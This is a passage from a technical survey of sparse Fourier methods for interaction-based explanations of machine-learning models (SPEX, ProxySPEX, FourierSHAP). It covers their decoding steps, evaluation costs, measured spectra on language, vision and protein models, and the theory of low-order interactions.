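A codeword here is a list with a 1 for every member of the set and a 0 for every other player, followed by the check bits. The shifts reveal the check bits but not the list, so the decoder fills the list with zeros and treats the result as a damaged codeword. Every member of the set then counts as an error, as does every check bit that noise has reversed. This is why the order of the set plus the number of noise errors must not exceed five.

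A bin's value may be close to zero after a shift, which makes its sign unreliable. Kang and colleagues therefore use Chase decoding, which also tries the most plausible alternative readings of the check bits. They accept a decoded set only if its label matches the bin and its pattern of signs correlates strongly with the bin's values. They then estimate the set's coefficient by correcting the signs of those values and averaging them.

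In the last step, message passing, SPEX subtracts each coefficient it has found from the matching bin in all three labelings. This can leave another coefficient alone in its bin, so SPEX decodes again and repeats both steps until it finds no new coefficients.

### The number of model calls

With $C$ labelings, the total is about

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\cdot\log_2 d.$$

Kang and colleagues set $C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$. For $d=100$ this gives $3\cdot256\cdot5\cdot6.64\approx25{,}500$ evaluations, compared with 79 million candidate interactions. The formula is approximate because BCH codes come only in certain lengths. The shortest code that corrects five errors and fits 100 players has 40 check bits. Adding the unshifted coalitions gives an exact count of $3\cdot256\cdot41=31{,}488$ evaluations. At 1,024 players the exact count is 43,008, only about a third more.

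The number of evaluations therefore depends little on the number of players and mostly on the number of bins and the highest order that the code must handle. Doubling the number of bins, to make room for more dominant coefficients, doubles the number of evaluations. Since SPEX fixes all its coalitions in advance, the model calls can run in parallel. The processing afterwards takes time proportional to $2^b(dt\log d+db)$, provided $t$ is much smaller than $d$. The running time of a LASSO over all sets of order five would grow roughly as $d^5$.

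Running 25,000 evaluations is practical for a small classifier but may not be for a large model. In the attention-head experiment, Butler and colleagues took about 1.7 seconds to evaluate each coalition of 96 heads. At that speed, explaining the behavior of three layers on one task with 25,000 evaluations in sequence would take about 12 hours.

### Earlier algorithms and the problem of noise

SPEX belongs to a line of work on sparse Fourier transforms that began around 2012. Kang and colleagues count a paper by Stobbe and Krause on learning Fourier-sparse set functions among the first. SPEX derives from SPRIGHT, an algorithm published by Li, Bradley, Pawar and Ramchandran in 2014 that already combined subsampling with removing the coefficients found so far. SPRIGHT failed on every problem in *SPEX* when it was applied to value functions without changes. The BCH code is one of the changes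 that made it work.

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues had already used the same strategy to find Möbius coefficients. There, too, coefficients collide in bins, and a coefficient found in one bin helps to clear another. The algorithm differs in how it identifies a coefficient's set. Removing a player from all the coalitions makes a Möbius coefficient vanish from the sum if its set contains that player, rather than reversing its sign. Comparing the bin before and after therefore shows whether the set contains any of the removed players. Finding a small set from such yes-or-no answers is known as group testing, after a wartime proposal to save on syphilis tests by pooling soldiers' blood samples. For $s$ coefficients of order at most $t$, the algorithm needs a number of evaluations proportional to $s\,t\log d$, much as SPEX does.

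These guarantees do not carry over well to noisy value functions, because the Möbius transform adds and subtracts outputs without averaging them. With $b=8$, noise in the model's outputs causes on average 6,561 times as much variance in a Möbius bin as in a Fourier bin. *Learning to Understand* includes noise in its analysis, but adds it to every bin after the transform, with the same fixed variance, and so leaves out how the transform amplifies noise in the outputs.

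Kang and colleagues also assumed that the important interactions are a random selection of sets, so finding one gives no hint about the others. They noted that this assumption is unlikely to hold for language, since words with a strong pairwise interaction tend to appear together in important triples. They added that a more specific algorithm could exploit such correlations.

### Fitting trees first

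ProxySPEX, by many of the same researchers, relies on exactly this kind of correlation. Its coalitions are random, with each player in or out with equal probability, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Evaluate the model on the sampled coalitions.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the output from the coalition.
3. Compute the exact Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees.
4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if cross-validation favors it, fit their values again by regression on the same samples.

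A decision tree splits the coalitions by whether one player is present, splits each group again by another player, and so on, until each path ends in a fixed number. Gradient boosting adds up many such trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Butler and colleagues choose among 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees, with a maximum depth of three or five, or no limit. No further model calls are needed after the first step.

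The third step uses a recursive rule that dates from work on learning decision trees in the early 1990s. Butler and colleagues take it from an algorithm that Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) describe in *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation*. Suppose a tree splits on player $i$, and let $A$ and $P$ be the Fourier coefficients of the branches for $i$ absent and $i$ present. For every set $T$ without $i$,

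$$F(T)=\frac{A(T)+P(T)}{2},\qquad F(T\cup\{i\})=\frac{A(T)-P(T)}{2}.$$

The half-sum is what the branches have in common, and the half-difference is what changes with player $i$. At the end of a path the output is constant, so only the empty set has a coefficient there.

Take a tree that first splits on "fails". If "fails" is absent, it returns 1. If "fails" is present, it splits on "never" and returns −3 when "never" is absent and 1 when it is present. In the lower split, the half-sum is $(-3+1)/2=-1$ and the half-difference is $(-3-1)/2=-2$. The branch with "fails" thus has a coefficient of −1 for the empty set and −2 for $\{\text{never}\}$, while the other branch has only a coefficient of 1 for the empty set. Applying the rule again at the top gives

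$$\begin{aligned}
F(\emptyset)&=\tfrac{1+(-1)}{2}=0, & F(\{\text{fails}\})&=\tfrac{1-(-1)}{2}=1,\\
F(\{\text{never}\})&=\tfrac{0+(-2)}{2}=-1, & F(\{\text{never},\text{fails}\})&=\tfrac{0-(-2)}{2}=1.
\end{aligned}$$

When only "fails" is present, the parity functions of $\{\text{fails}\}$ and of the pair are both −1 and that of $\{\text{never}\}$ is +1, so the sum is $-1-1-1=-3$, which is the correct value. The pair has even order, so it contributes nothing to the Shapley values, which are −2 for "fails" and 2 for "never".

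A tree of depth $D$ has at most $4^D$ non-zero Fourier coefficients, none of order above $D$. An ensemble's coefficients are the sums of its trees' coefficients. A thousand trees of depth five could have up to about a million between them, though many will be for the same sets of inputs. Because there can be so many, ProxySPEX keeps only the largest.

ProxySPEX doesn't require a fixed number of model evaluations. Butler and colleagues tested it with between $2d\log_2 d$ and $8d\log_2 d$, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 players. They report that it matches the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations. Fitting ProxySPEX's trees often takes longer than SPEX's decoding, so SPEX is often faster on the same number of evaluations. But SPEX needs more evaluations, so ProxySPEX was about three times as fast overall for a small sentiment classifier and five times as fast for a larger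 image-and-text model. For the 96 attention heads, 5,000 evaluations took about two and a half hours.

### Why trees need a hierarchy

The savings depend on the tree-fitting procedure, which considers splits on one player at a time and picks the split that most reduces the squared error. If the coalitions are random and plentiful, a first split on player $i$ reduces the mean squared error by exactly $F(\{i\})^2$, so the procedure splits first on players with large first-order coefficients.

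After that split, the tree can detect interactions with $i$. In the branch where $i$ is absent, the first-order coefficient of another player $j$ is $F(\{j\})+F(\{i,j\})$, and in the branch where $i$ is present it is $F(\{j\})-F(\{i,j\})$. A large pairwise coefficient now looks like a large effect of $j$ alone, so the next split can pick it up. If $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ all have large coefficients, a tree can find them in that order, and Butler and colleagues cite a proof by Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian that decision trees learn such "staircase" functions. Boosting helps when there are several staircases, because one tree can fit one staircase and later trees can fit the rest. A random forest averages trees fitted separately, so each tree has to fit all the staircases at once.

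When an interaction of order five is present without its subsets, splitting on up to four of its members does not reduce the error at all. Only a split on the fifth member, after the other four are on the same path, captures the interaction. If the first four splits on a path were on four different players chosen at random from 100, the chance that all four would be members of the interaction would be about one in 780,000.

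Butler and colleagues tested this case with two artificial functions built from ten random sets of five players. The first function has coefficients only for the ten sets. The second also has a coefficient for every subset of those sets, around 300 in total. They drew all the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, and fitted a LASSO, a random forest, a neural network and boosted trees to samples of each function. Boosted trees did far better than the other surrogates on the second function, but did poorly on the first, although it is much sparser.

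Isolated interactions should be the easier case for SPEX. Ten coefficients rarely collide in 256 bins, and because all the others are exactly zero, a bin with one coefficient gives check bits without errors, so the code can still identify sets of five. A few hundred coefficients would produce many more collisions. SPEX thus needs the coefficients to be few and of low order, whereas ProxySPEX needs coefficients whose subsets also matter.

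A surrogate that misses an isolated interaction among a set $T$ of five members also gives the wrong Shapley values, because each member should receive $-2F(T)/5$ from that interaction. The Banzhaf values would be unaffected.

### Transforming the whole predictor

SPEX and ProxySPEX start over for every input, so a bank explaining a million of its model's credit decisions would have to run either algorithm a million times. FourierSHAP, the algorithm in *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation*, instead analyzes the model once and reuses the result. The paper's final version appeared at NeurIPS as *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025).

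Like Morales, Gorji and colleagues expand the predictor itself and not the value function of one input. For a predictor $h$ with $d$ binary features, the expansion runs over all possible inputs $x$:

$$h(x)=\sum_{T\subseteq[d]}H(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in T}x_i}.$$

Here 0 and 1 are actual values of a feature, such as two variants of a protein at one site, not markers for absent and present. A coefficient $H(T)$ describes how the features in $T$ interact across all inputs, whereas $F(T)$ describes how they interact when we mask parts of a single input.

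For a black-box model, the first step is to compute a sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform with a 2019 algorithm by Amrollahi, Zandieh, Kapralov and Krause. If $h$ has $s$ non-zero coefficients, the number of model calls is proportional to $ds$, or to $sk\log d$ if the order is also at most $k$. If $h$ is only approximately sparse, the squared error is at most a constant times that of the best approximation with $s$ coefficients. If the model is an ensemble of decision trees, the recursive rule gives its coefficients exactly. ProxySPEX fits trees to the masked outputs of another model and applies the same rule to those trees, which gives coefficients over coalitions.

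The second step turns the coefficients $H(T)$ into Shapley values for a given input $x^*$. Absent features take their values from a set $B$ of background rows. Gorji and colleagues derive the formula by a counting argument, but it also follows from the rule for parity functions. Consider one background row $x$ and one set $T$, and let $T_x$ be the members of $T$ whose values differ between $x$ and $x^*$. Starting from $x$ and switching the features in a coalition $S$ to their values in $x^*$ changes the sign of the parity term once for every member of $T_x$ in $S$. As a function of $S$, the term is therefore

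$$(-1)^{\sum_{j\in T}x_j}\,(-1)^{|S\cap T_x|},$$

which is a fixed sign times the parity function $\chi_{T_x}(S)$. Each member of $T_x$ receives $-2/|T_x|$ times that sign if $|T_x|$ is odd, and zero if it is even. Averaging over the rows and adding up the terms gives

$$\phi_i=-\frac{2}{|B|}\sum_{T\ni i}H(T)\sum_{\substack{x\in B:\ i\in T_x\\ |T_x|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{(-1)^{\sum_{j\in T}x_j}}{|T_x|}.$$

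Computing all $d$ Shapley values takes a number of operations proportional to $d\cdot|B|\cdot s$. With 40 features, 100 background rows and 1,000 coefficients, that is on the order of four million simple operations, with no further calls to the model. The values are exact for the sparse approximation of $h$, so any error comes from that approximation.

By the same argument, each coefficient $H(T)$ of the predictor contributes to the coefficients $F(T_x)$ of the value function, where $T_x$ is always a subset of $T$. A predictor without interactions above order $k$ therefore has no value function with interactions above order $k$. However, a sparse predictor need not have a sparse value function. The parity of ten features has a single non-zero coefficient over its inputs, but different background rows differ from $x^*$ in different features, so the value function may have up to 1,024 non-zero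 coefficients. Conversely, if the background is one row that differs from $x^*$ in three features, the value function has at most eight non-zero coefficients, however complicated the predictor is.

A text model can have sparse value functions for individual reviews even if no sparse formula could describe the model on all reviews. Encoding 14-word reviews from a vocabulary of 30,000 words would take 420,000 binary features, one for each word in each position, while the masking function of a single review has only 14 players. FourierSHAP therefore suits models with a moderate number of discrete features. It was tested on three protein datasets and one on the speed of graphics-processor programs, which have between 13 and 236 binary features.

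Binary coding can cause a problem even at that size. The dataset on graphics processors has 14 settings with several options each, which Gorji and colleagues code as 40 binary features, one per option. Exactly one feature per setting should equal 1, but at most about two in a million of the $2^{40}$ binary inputs satisfy this. The sparse transform weights all $2^{40}$ inputs equally, and Gorji and colleagues test its $R^2$ on random binary inputs, so the score for this dataset almost entirely reflects inputs that cannot occur. Morales extends the Fourier approach to general discrete inputs, which can avoid this coding.

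FourierSHAP saves more time when more explanations are needed, because they all share one sparse transform, which is usually the slowest part. In the experiments, the transform took from about ten seconds to several minutes, and the time grew linearly with the number of coefficients. FourierSHAP computed the Shapley values 10 to 10,000 times faster than other methods. Its advantage over specialized algorithms for tree ensembles shrank as the trees became deeper, because the number of coefficients can grow as $4^D$, where $D$ is the tree depth. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2025) likewise shares computation across many queries for models of biological sequences, since a study may need explanations for thousands of sequences.

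## What do measurements on trained models show?

Kang and colleagues ran SPEX on 360 inputs from three datasets. Sentiment consists of 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, with words as players. The model is DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, and the value function is the logit of the positive class. HotpotQA contains questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, with the articles' sentences as players. DROP contains questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph, with words as players. For HotpotQA and DROP, the model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, and the value function is based on the probability of the model's original answer.

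The budget rose from 16,128 evaluations for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for the longest. The table compares the average $R^2$ of SPEX with that of two regressions. The linear regression has one coefficient per player. The other adds a coefficient for every pair of players and was practical only for inputs of up to 63 players.

| Dataset (players) | Number of players | Coefficients found by SPEX | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, all pairs |
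|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (words) | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| | 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| | 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | |
| | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | |
| | 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | |
| | 512–1,013 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 | |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | |
| DROP (words) | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| | 64–127 | 56 | 0.51 | 0.30 | |
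| | 128–255 | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 | |
| | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | |
| | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| | 16–31 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| | 32–63 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | |

Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 20% on long inputs over methods that score features one at a time, but the improvement varies widely. For reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX explains 21 percentage points more of the variance than the linear regression, but only 12 points more for the longest reviews. On DROP, the difference is 24 points for paragraphs of 128 to 255 words and 4 points for the next length group.

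The best evidence for sparsity comes from inputs short enough for the larger regressions, where a small selection of coefficients gives a higher $R^2$ than all coefficients up to a fixed order. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, the regression on all pairs has between 529 and 2,017 coefficients and reaches an $R^2$ of 0.90, while SPEX reaches 0.93 with about 150. For questions with 8 to 15 sentences, a regression on every set of up to four sentences has up to 1,941 coefficients and reaches 0.84, while SPEX reaches 0.87 with about 108.

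The evidence is weaker for Llama on longer texts. On DROP, SPEX leaves between a third and a half of the variance unexplained at every length. On HotpotQA, it leaves more than 30% unexplained for texts of 16 or more sentences, and the regression on all pairs is slightly better for texts of 32 to 63 sentences. These figures show that a few dozen coefficients hold a large part of the energy in these value functions, but they don't show that those coefficients hold nearly all of it.

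Linear surrogates made from Shapley values did much worse than the linear regressions in the table. Their average $R^2$ was 0.62 for the shortest reviews and −17.31 for the longest, and was negative in 11 of the 17 groups. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the model's output, not to predict it on random masks. Errors in estimating the Shapley values may also have lowered the $R^2$.

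### Was the missing energy spread out or just not found?

The unexplained variance could come from many small coefficients or from moderately large ones that SPEX missed. SPEX found fewer coefficients for longer reviews, which suggests that it missed some. The model's output is unlikely to depend on fewer words and interactions for a review of more than 1,000 words than for one of 12 words. But SPEX used the same 256 bins for both, and it can only identify coefficients that stand out from the noise in their bins.

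Butler and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For their study of hierarchy, they ran SPEX on 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words, with the same type of model, until the $R^2$ exceeded 0.9. With the number of bins fixed at 256, the average $R^2$ for reviews of this length had been only 0.76. A sparse surrogate could therefore explain at least part of the roughly one quarter of the variance that the fixed setting missed.

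However, that surrogate may need many more than 100 coefficients. When Butler and colleagues truncated these spectra to the $k$ largest coefficients, faithfulness rose steadily with $k$. If a few coefficients had dominated and the rest had been negligible, faithfulness would have risen steeply and then leveled off. They did not repeat the experiment on DROP or HotpotQA, so it is unknown whether the same pattern holds for Llama.

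### How much energy lies at each order

Kang and colleagues report only that the order is less than five most of the time, and do not tabulate energy by order. Their regressions give an approximate energy share for each order, which is the increase in $R^2$ from the order below. For example, $R^2$ on short reviews was 0.84, 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00 for orders one to four.

| Dataset | Number of players | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Remainder |
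|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 84% | 12% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| | 16–31 | 75% | 18% | 5% | | 2% |
| | 32–63 | 68% | 22% | | | 10% |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 38% | 25% | 14% | 7% | 16% |
| | 16–31 | 49% | 17% | 6% | | 28% |
| | 32–63 | 45% | 14% | | | 41% |
| DROP | 32–63 | 29% | 24% | | | 47% |

The remainder includes all higher orders and the regression's fitting error. That error matters most for questions with 16 to 31 sentences, where the third-order regression fitted up to 4,992 coefficients to 21,504 evaluations. The error is small for the shortest questions, so about 15% of their energy probably lies above order four.

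DistilBERT's value functions for short reviews are thus close to additive, with a modest contribution from pairs, while Llama's value functions for questions are further from additive. HotpotQA was built to make readers combine several sentences, and Kang and colleagues note that none of their examples needs more than three. If the model's output were an AND of three sentences, orders one and two would have equal energy and there would be none above order three. The measured function has less energy at order two than an AND would, and some above order three.

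Some of the interactions correspond to the structure of the task. In one example with 128 sentences, the largest third-order interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Across the dataset, the ten most important interactions from SPEX contained more of the annotated sentences than the top ten from two third-order regression methods, at every budget. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate interpretability tools, objects that the annotations only list individual sentences, whereas SPEX returns combinations of them. The comparison can confirm that SPEX finds the relevant sentences, but it gives little evidence that the model combines them as the interaction indicates.

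### About 200 coefficients, and their subsets

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the same three datasets and on MS-COCO, a collection of images with captions. For MS-COCO, they used CLIP-ViT-B/32, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match. The players were 48 image patches and the words of the caption, 60 to 85 in total. The value function was CLIP's training loss for the pair, computed against the other images and captions. For HotpotQA and DROP, the paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model used in the SPEX experiments.

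At the budgets tested, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than a LASSO with one coefficient per player. The LASSO, which cannot represent interactions, stopped improving as the budget grew, but ProxySPEX kept improving. With so few evaluations, SPEX often did no better than the LASSO.

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients match the faithfulness of the full fitted trees on Sentiment and MS-COCO. The Sentiment reviews, which had up to 512 words, needed more coefficients than the MS-COCO image-caption pairs. *SPEX* reports counts of the same order of magnitude, using a different recovery method.

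The hierarchy rates come from the 20 reviews mentioned above and from 20 image-caption pairs. Butler and colleagues found a direct subset rate of more than 80% and a staircase rate close to 100%. The strong hierarchy rate, which requires all subsets to be present, fell somewhat as they included more coefficients, so the smaller coefficients more often lack some of their subsets. Forty inputs and two models are a narrow basis for a general claim about language models. Neither CLIP nor the DistilBERT classifier generates text, so none of these rates describes a model like Llama.

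Butler and colleagues also tested the surrogates on inputs that were not randomly masked. They used each surrogate to choose the features whose removal from the full input would change the model's output most, and then removed them. Removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by the LASSO. Since these masked inputs are close to the original, the interactions seem to carry information about more than the half-masked texts on which the trees were trained.

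### Training images, attention heads and proteins

For training data, Butler and colleagues used results from Ilyas and colleagues, who had trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10. Butler and colleagues fitted ProxySPEX to the classifiers' margins on 60 test images, six from each of the ten classes. With each training image as a player, there are about 1.25 billion possible pairs but only six evaluations per player. With 100 words as players, ProxySPEX had between 13 and 53 evaluations per player.

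They found two kinds of interactions. Some pairs of training images were near-duplicates, so the second image added little once the first was present. Other pairs, often from different classes, were complementary: their effect together was larger than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because they jointly shaped the boundary between two classes. Pairs were sorted with a heuristic, which in one case classified two redundant pictures of birds as complementary. The results show that such interactions exist and that some are easy to interpret, but without an $R^2$ or a breakdown of energy, they provide little evidence about whether the value function is sparse.

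Butler and colleagues studied the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They analysed three groups of three layers separately, at the beginning, middle and end of the network, which gives 96 players per group. They evaluated 5,000 random subsets of heads on 120 history questions, setting the other heads to zero and scaling up the output of the remaining ones to compensate. They then split the energy of the fitted spectrum into effects of single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers.

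The share of interactions increased markedly in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from heads in the same layer. When the surrogate was used to choose which heads to keep, the pruned model was more accurate on 111 other questions than models pruned with a LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. The increase in deeper layers may partly reflect rounding, because accuracy on 120 questions can only change in steps of 1/120. If removing heads from the last layers affects only a few questions, the rounding can look like interactions between heads, and would make up a larger share of the energy there than in layers where removal does more damage.

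Spectra of protein models vary between proteins. Dickman and colleagues studied a model that proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein shape, with the sequences' predicted stability as the reward. For the protein 2KVV, first-order coefficients dominated, so a linear surrogate would probably be enough. For R6-560, interactions mattered much more. They found similar concentration at low orders across their whole test set, and again when they replaced stability with a score for how natural a sequence looks. They had expected this because earlier biological studies found that a few interacting groups account for most of the joint effect of several mutations.

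These spectra describe a generative model combined with a learned stability predictor, not real proteins, and the interactions could come from either network. An average over inputs can also hide differences like the one between 2KVV and R6-560, where the same two networks produced a nearly additive function in one case and substantial interactions in the other.

### Tree models and deep networks

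Fumagalli and colleagues compared the spectra of different types of model. Six of their eight value functions come from boosted trees trained on tabular data. The number of features ranges from 15 for house prices to 101 for crime rates. The other two value functions come from neural networks, DistilBERT applied to 14-token excerpts from film reviews and a vision transformer that classifies photographs divided into a grid of 16 patches.

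In the spectra that SPEX recovered for the tree models, energy fell rapidly with order and was negligible beyond order five. DistilBERT and the vision transformer kept substantial energy at higher orders, and Fumagalli and colleagues describe the spectra of such networks as "dense, long-tailed". They also base their estimator on the observation that a few Fourier interactions often approximate machine-learned value functions well. These two statements may be compatible, depending on the size of the tail, but the text gives no percentages for it.

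Results from a second method also support this contrast. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a method by Zhou and colleagues that treats all interactions of order five and above as zero. It gave very accurate Shapley values for most of the tree models and poor ones for both networks, as we would expect if only the networks have important high-order interactions. SPEX is also biased toward low orders, which would tend to hide the high-order tail.

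Some of the difference comes from the structure of the models. The depth of a tree limits the order of its interactions, and boosted trees are usually shallow, but a transformer has no such limit. The tree models also take tabular features and average over background rows, whereas the networks take words or image patches and replace the missing ones with a fixed baseline. A neural network trained on the same tables would show how much of the difference is due to the model, but Fumagalli and colleagues did not include one.

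The choice of players can also shift energy between orders. Suppose three groups of four words interact, and each of the 64 triples with one word from each group has the same coefficient $c$. With words as players, these triples have a total energy of $64c^2$. If each group is one player instead, all 64 terms become the same parity function, so their coefficients add up to $64c$ and the energy is $4{,}096c^2$, which is 64 times as much. Grouping multiplies the energy of equal first-order coefficients by only four. Large players can therefore make high-order interactions more prominent when the coefficients have the same sign. This may partly explain why 16 large image patches, or the sentences in HotpotQA, have more high-order energy than the words of a review.

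### Can DistilBERT be both sparse and long-tailed?

A function can have both properties. With 14 players there are 16,384 coefficients, of which 12,911 have order six or higher. If these high-order coefficients shared 5% of the energy equally, the magnitude of each would be about 0.2% of the function's standard deviation. A hundred low-order coefficients could hold the other 95%, and a surrogate with those hundred would have an $R^2$ of 0.95. Such a function would count as sparse if we required a small set of coefficients to hold 90% of the energy, but not if we required 99%.

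This could reconcile the two studies of DistilBERT for longer reviews. The surrogates of Kang and colleagues explain 71% to 87% of the variance for reviews of 64 words or more, and the remaining 13% to 29% could come from a tail of small Fourier coefficients.

For short reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX and the regression up to order four both had an average $R^2$ of 1.00 to two decimal places. SPEX used enough evaluations at this length to cover most or all of the coalitions, so these figures are close to exact measurements. The energy above order four can therefore be at most about half a percent on average. Fumagalli and colleagues found significant energy at high orders in excerpts of 14 tokens, which are almost the same length. Both studies used words or parts of words as players, so a difference in the number or size of the players cannot explain why their results differ for short texts.

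The value functions must differ in some other way. The texts are different, and an excerpt cut from a longer review may be harder to classify than a complete short one. The fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT or the tokens that replace missing words may also differ. So may the recorded output. Kang and colleagues recorded a logit, which can keep rising or falling as evidence accumulates. A probability levels off near 0 and 1, and this alone creates interactions, because a word matters less when the other words already push the probability close to 0 or 1.

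The effect can be large. If an additive logit depends on many equally important words and we record only whether it is above its average, the result is the majority function. A standard result in O'Donnell's textbook puts about 64% of this function's energy at order one, 11% at order three and 26% at order five and above. A probability is smoother and would have a smaller tail, but a very confident classifier comes close to the majority function. The same network could therefore look nearly additive in a study that uses logits and long-tailed in one that uses probabilities. One could test this by running both versions of DistilBERT on all 16,384 coalitions of the same excerpts and computing the spectrum from both the logits and the probabilities.

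### Which models have been measured

Coefficient counts or energy shares have been published for language models ranging from DistilBERT (66 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). For Llama-3.1-8B, the measured spectrum describes attention heads rather than words. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* remarks that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets. Most of the figures above come from overlapping groups of authors who used the same three or four datasets.

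Kang and colleagues also ran SPEX on a larger commercial model, GPT-4o mini, using a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a strong fourth-order interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This interaction pushed the model toward the wrong answer, perhaps because the model had memorized the original problem. Llama-3.2-3B did equally badly, but its important interactions involved other words, such as "you haven't yet", so two models that make the same mistake can have quite different spectra. The experiment illustrates what an interaction can reveal, but it doesn't add to the evidence on sparsity, because Kang and colleagues don't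 report an $R^2$ or the number of coefficients for either model.

Other studies of language models use AND interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that in all the models it tested, a few interactions were strong and the large majority were negligible. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also tests empirically whether these interactions are sparse. These results make it more plausible that sparsity of some kind is common in language models. They carry over to the Fourier basis only if the strong interactions are low-order, because a high-order AND is dense in that basis.

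## Why would a trained model have few high-order interactions?

The interactions in a decision tree have low order because of how the tree is built. For neural networks, most of the theory describes how the output varies across all possible inputs, but a Shapley value depends on masked versions of a single input.

### Decision trees

A tree of depth $D$ checks at most $D$ features on the path to each leaf. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, writes the tree's output as a sum over its leaves, where each term is the leaf's value times a function that equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. This function depends only on the features on the path, so it has no interactions above order $D$ and at most $2^D$ nonzero Fourier coefficients. Since the tree has at most $2^D$ leaves, it has at most $4^D$ nonzero coefficients. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That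 Answers Membership Queries* (2017) gives a bound of $s\,2^D+1$ for a tree with $s$ leaves, which is much lower if only a few branches are long.

The same bounds apply when we mask parts of one input, even if the features are continuous. Suppose a tree checks whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140. The check uses the patient's own value if blood pressure is in the coalition, and the value from a background row otherwise. Whether a coalition leads to a given leaf therefore depends only on which features on that leaf's path are in the coalition. Averaging over background rows doesn't change this, so the masked function also has at most $4^D$ nonzero coefficients, however many rows we use.

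*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) explains that TreeSHAP uses a different rule by default. Without a background dataset, TreeSHAP follows both branches when a feature is missing and weights each by the share of training data that took it. Each leaf's contribution still depends only on the features on its path, so the bounds hold. The bounds can fail if we instead average over the missing features conditional on the present ones. For example, when blood pressure is missing, age and weight help to predict it, so they can interact in the masked function even if the tree never splits on either.

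The bounds also apply only to the raw score, because converting a boosted ensemble's score into a probability can create interactions of any order. For a tree of depth 20, $4^D$ is about a trillion, so the count is useful only for shallow trees.

### Low sensitivity

Without a tree's structure, we can still bound high-order energy if the output changes little when one player joins or leaves. The total influence $I$ measures this change and equals $\sum_j jW_j$, where $W_j$ is the energy at order $j$. Every term above order $k$ enters this sum with a weight of more than $k$, so

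$$\sum_{j>k}W_j\le\frac1k\sum_{j>k}jW_j\le\frac{I}{k}.$$

We can tighten the bound by subtracting the variance $V$ from $I$. Since $I-V=\sum_{j\ge1}(j-1)W_j$, the energy above order $k$ is at most $(I-V)/k$. If $I=1.5V$, the first bound allows 30% of the non-constant energy above order five and the second allows 10%.

A small total influence limits the share of energy at high orders only if it is small relative to the variance. The AND of ten features has a total influence of only about 0.005, because its output is almost always 0, but its variance is even smaller, about 0.001, so its average order is five. The bounds can also be very loose. For the majority function of 101 players, $I$ is about eight times $V$, so neither bound limits the energy above order four, although only about a quarter of the energy is there. Bun obtains a better bound for majority by flipping many players at random,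 and this bound does not grow with the number of players.

A transformer might have low influence because each attention head averages over many positions, so changing one input bit typically has only a small effect. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies this in transformers that read a string of $n$ bits and return one number. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations by their spread, can magnify the effect when the spread is small. A transformer that computes the parity of a long string has to rely on this magnification, which small random changes to its parameters destroy.

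Their theorem assumes outputs between −1 and 1 and activations with more than 12 times as many dimensions as the network has layers. For long inputs, a tiny random change to the parameters then changes the output by a mean square of at least about

$$\frac{I}{2n},$$

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the activations get wider. Here $I$ is the total influence over uniformly random bit strings. If the average order grows in proportion to $n$, the bound stays above zero however small the parameter change is. Training must then find an isolated point in parameter space, which helps explain why transformers struggle to learn parity.

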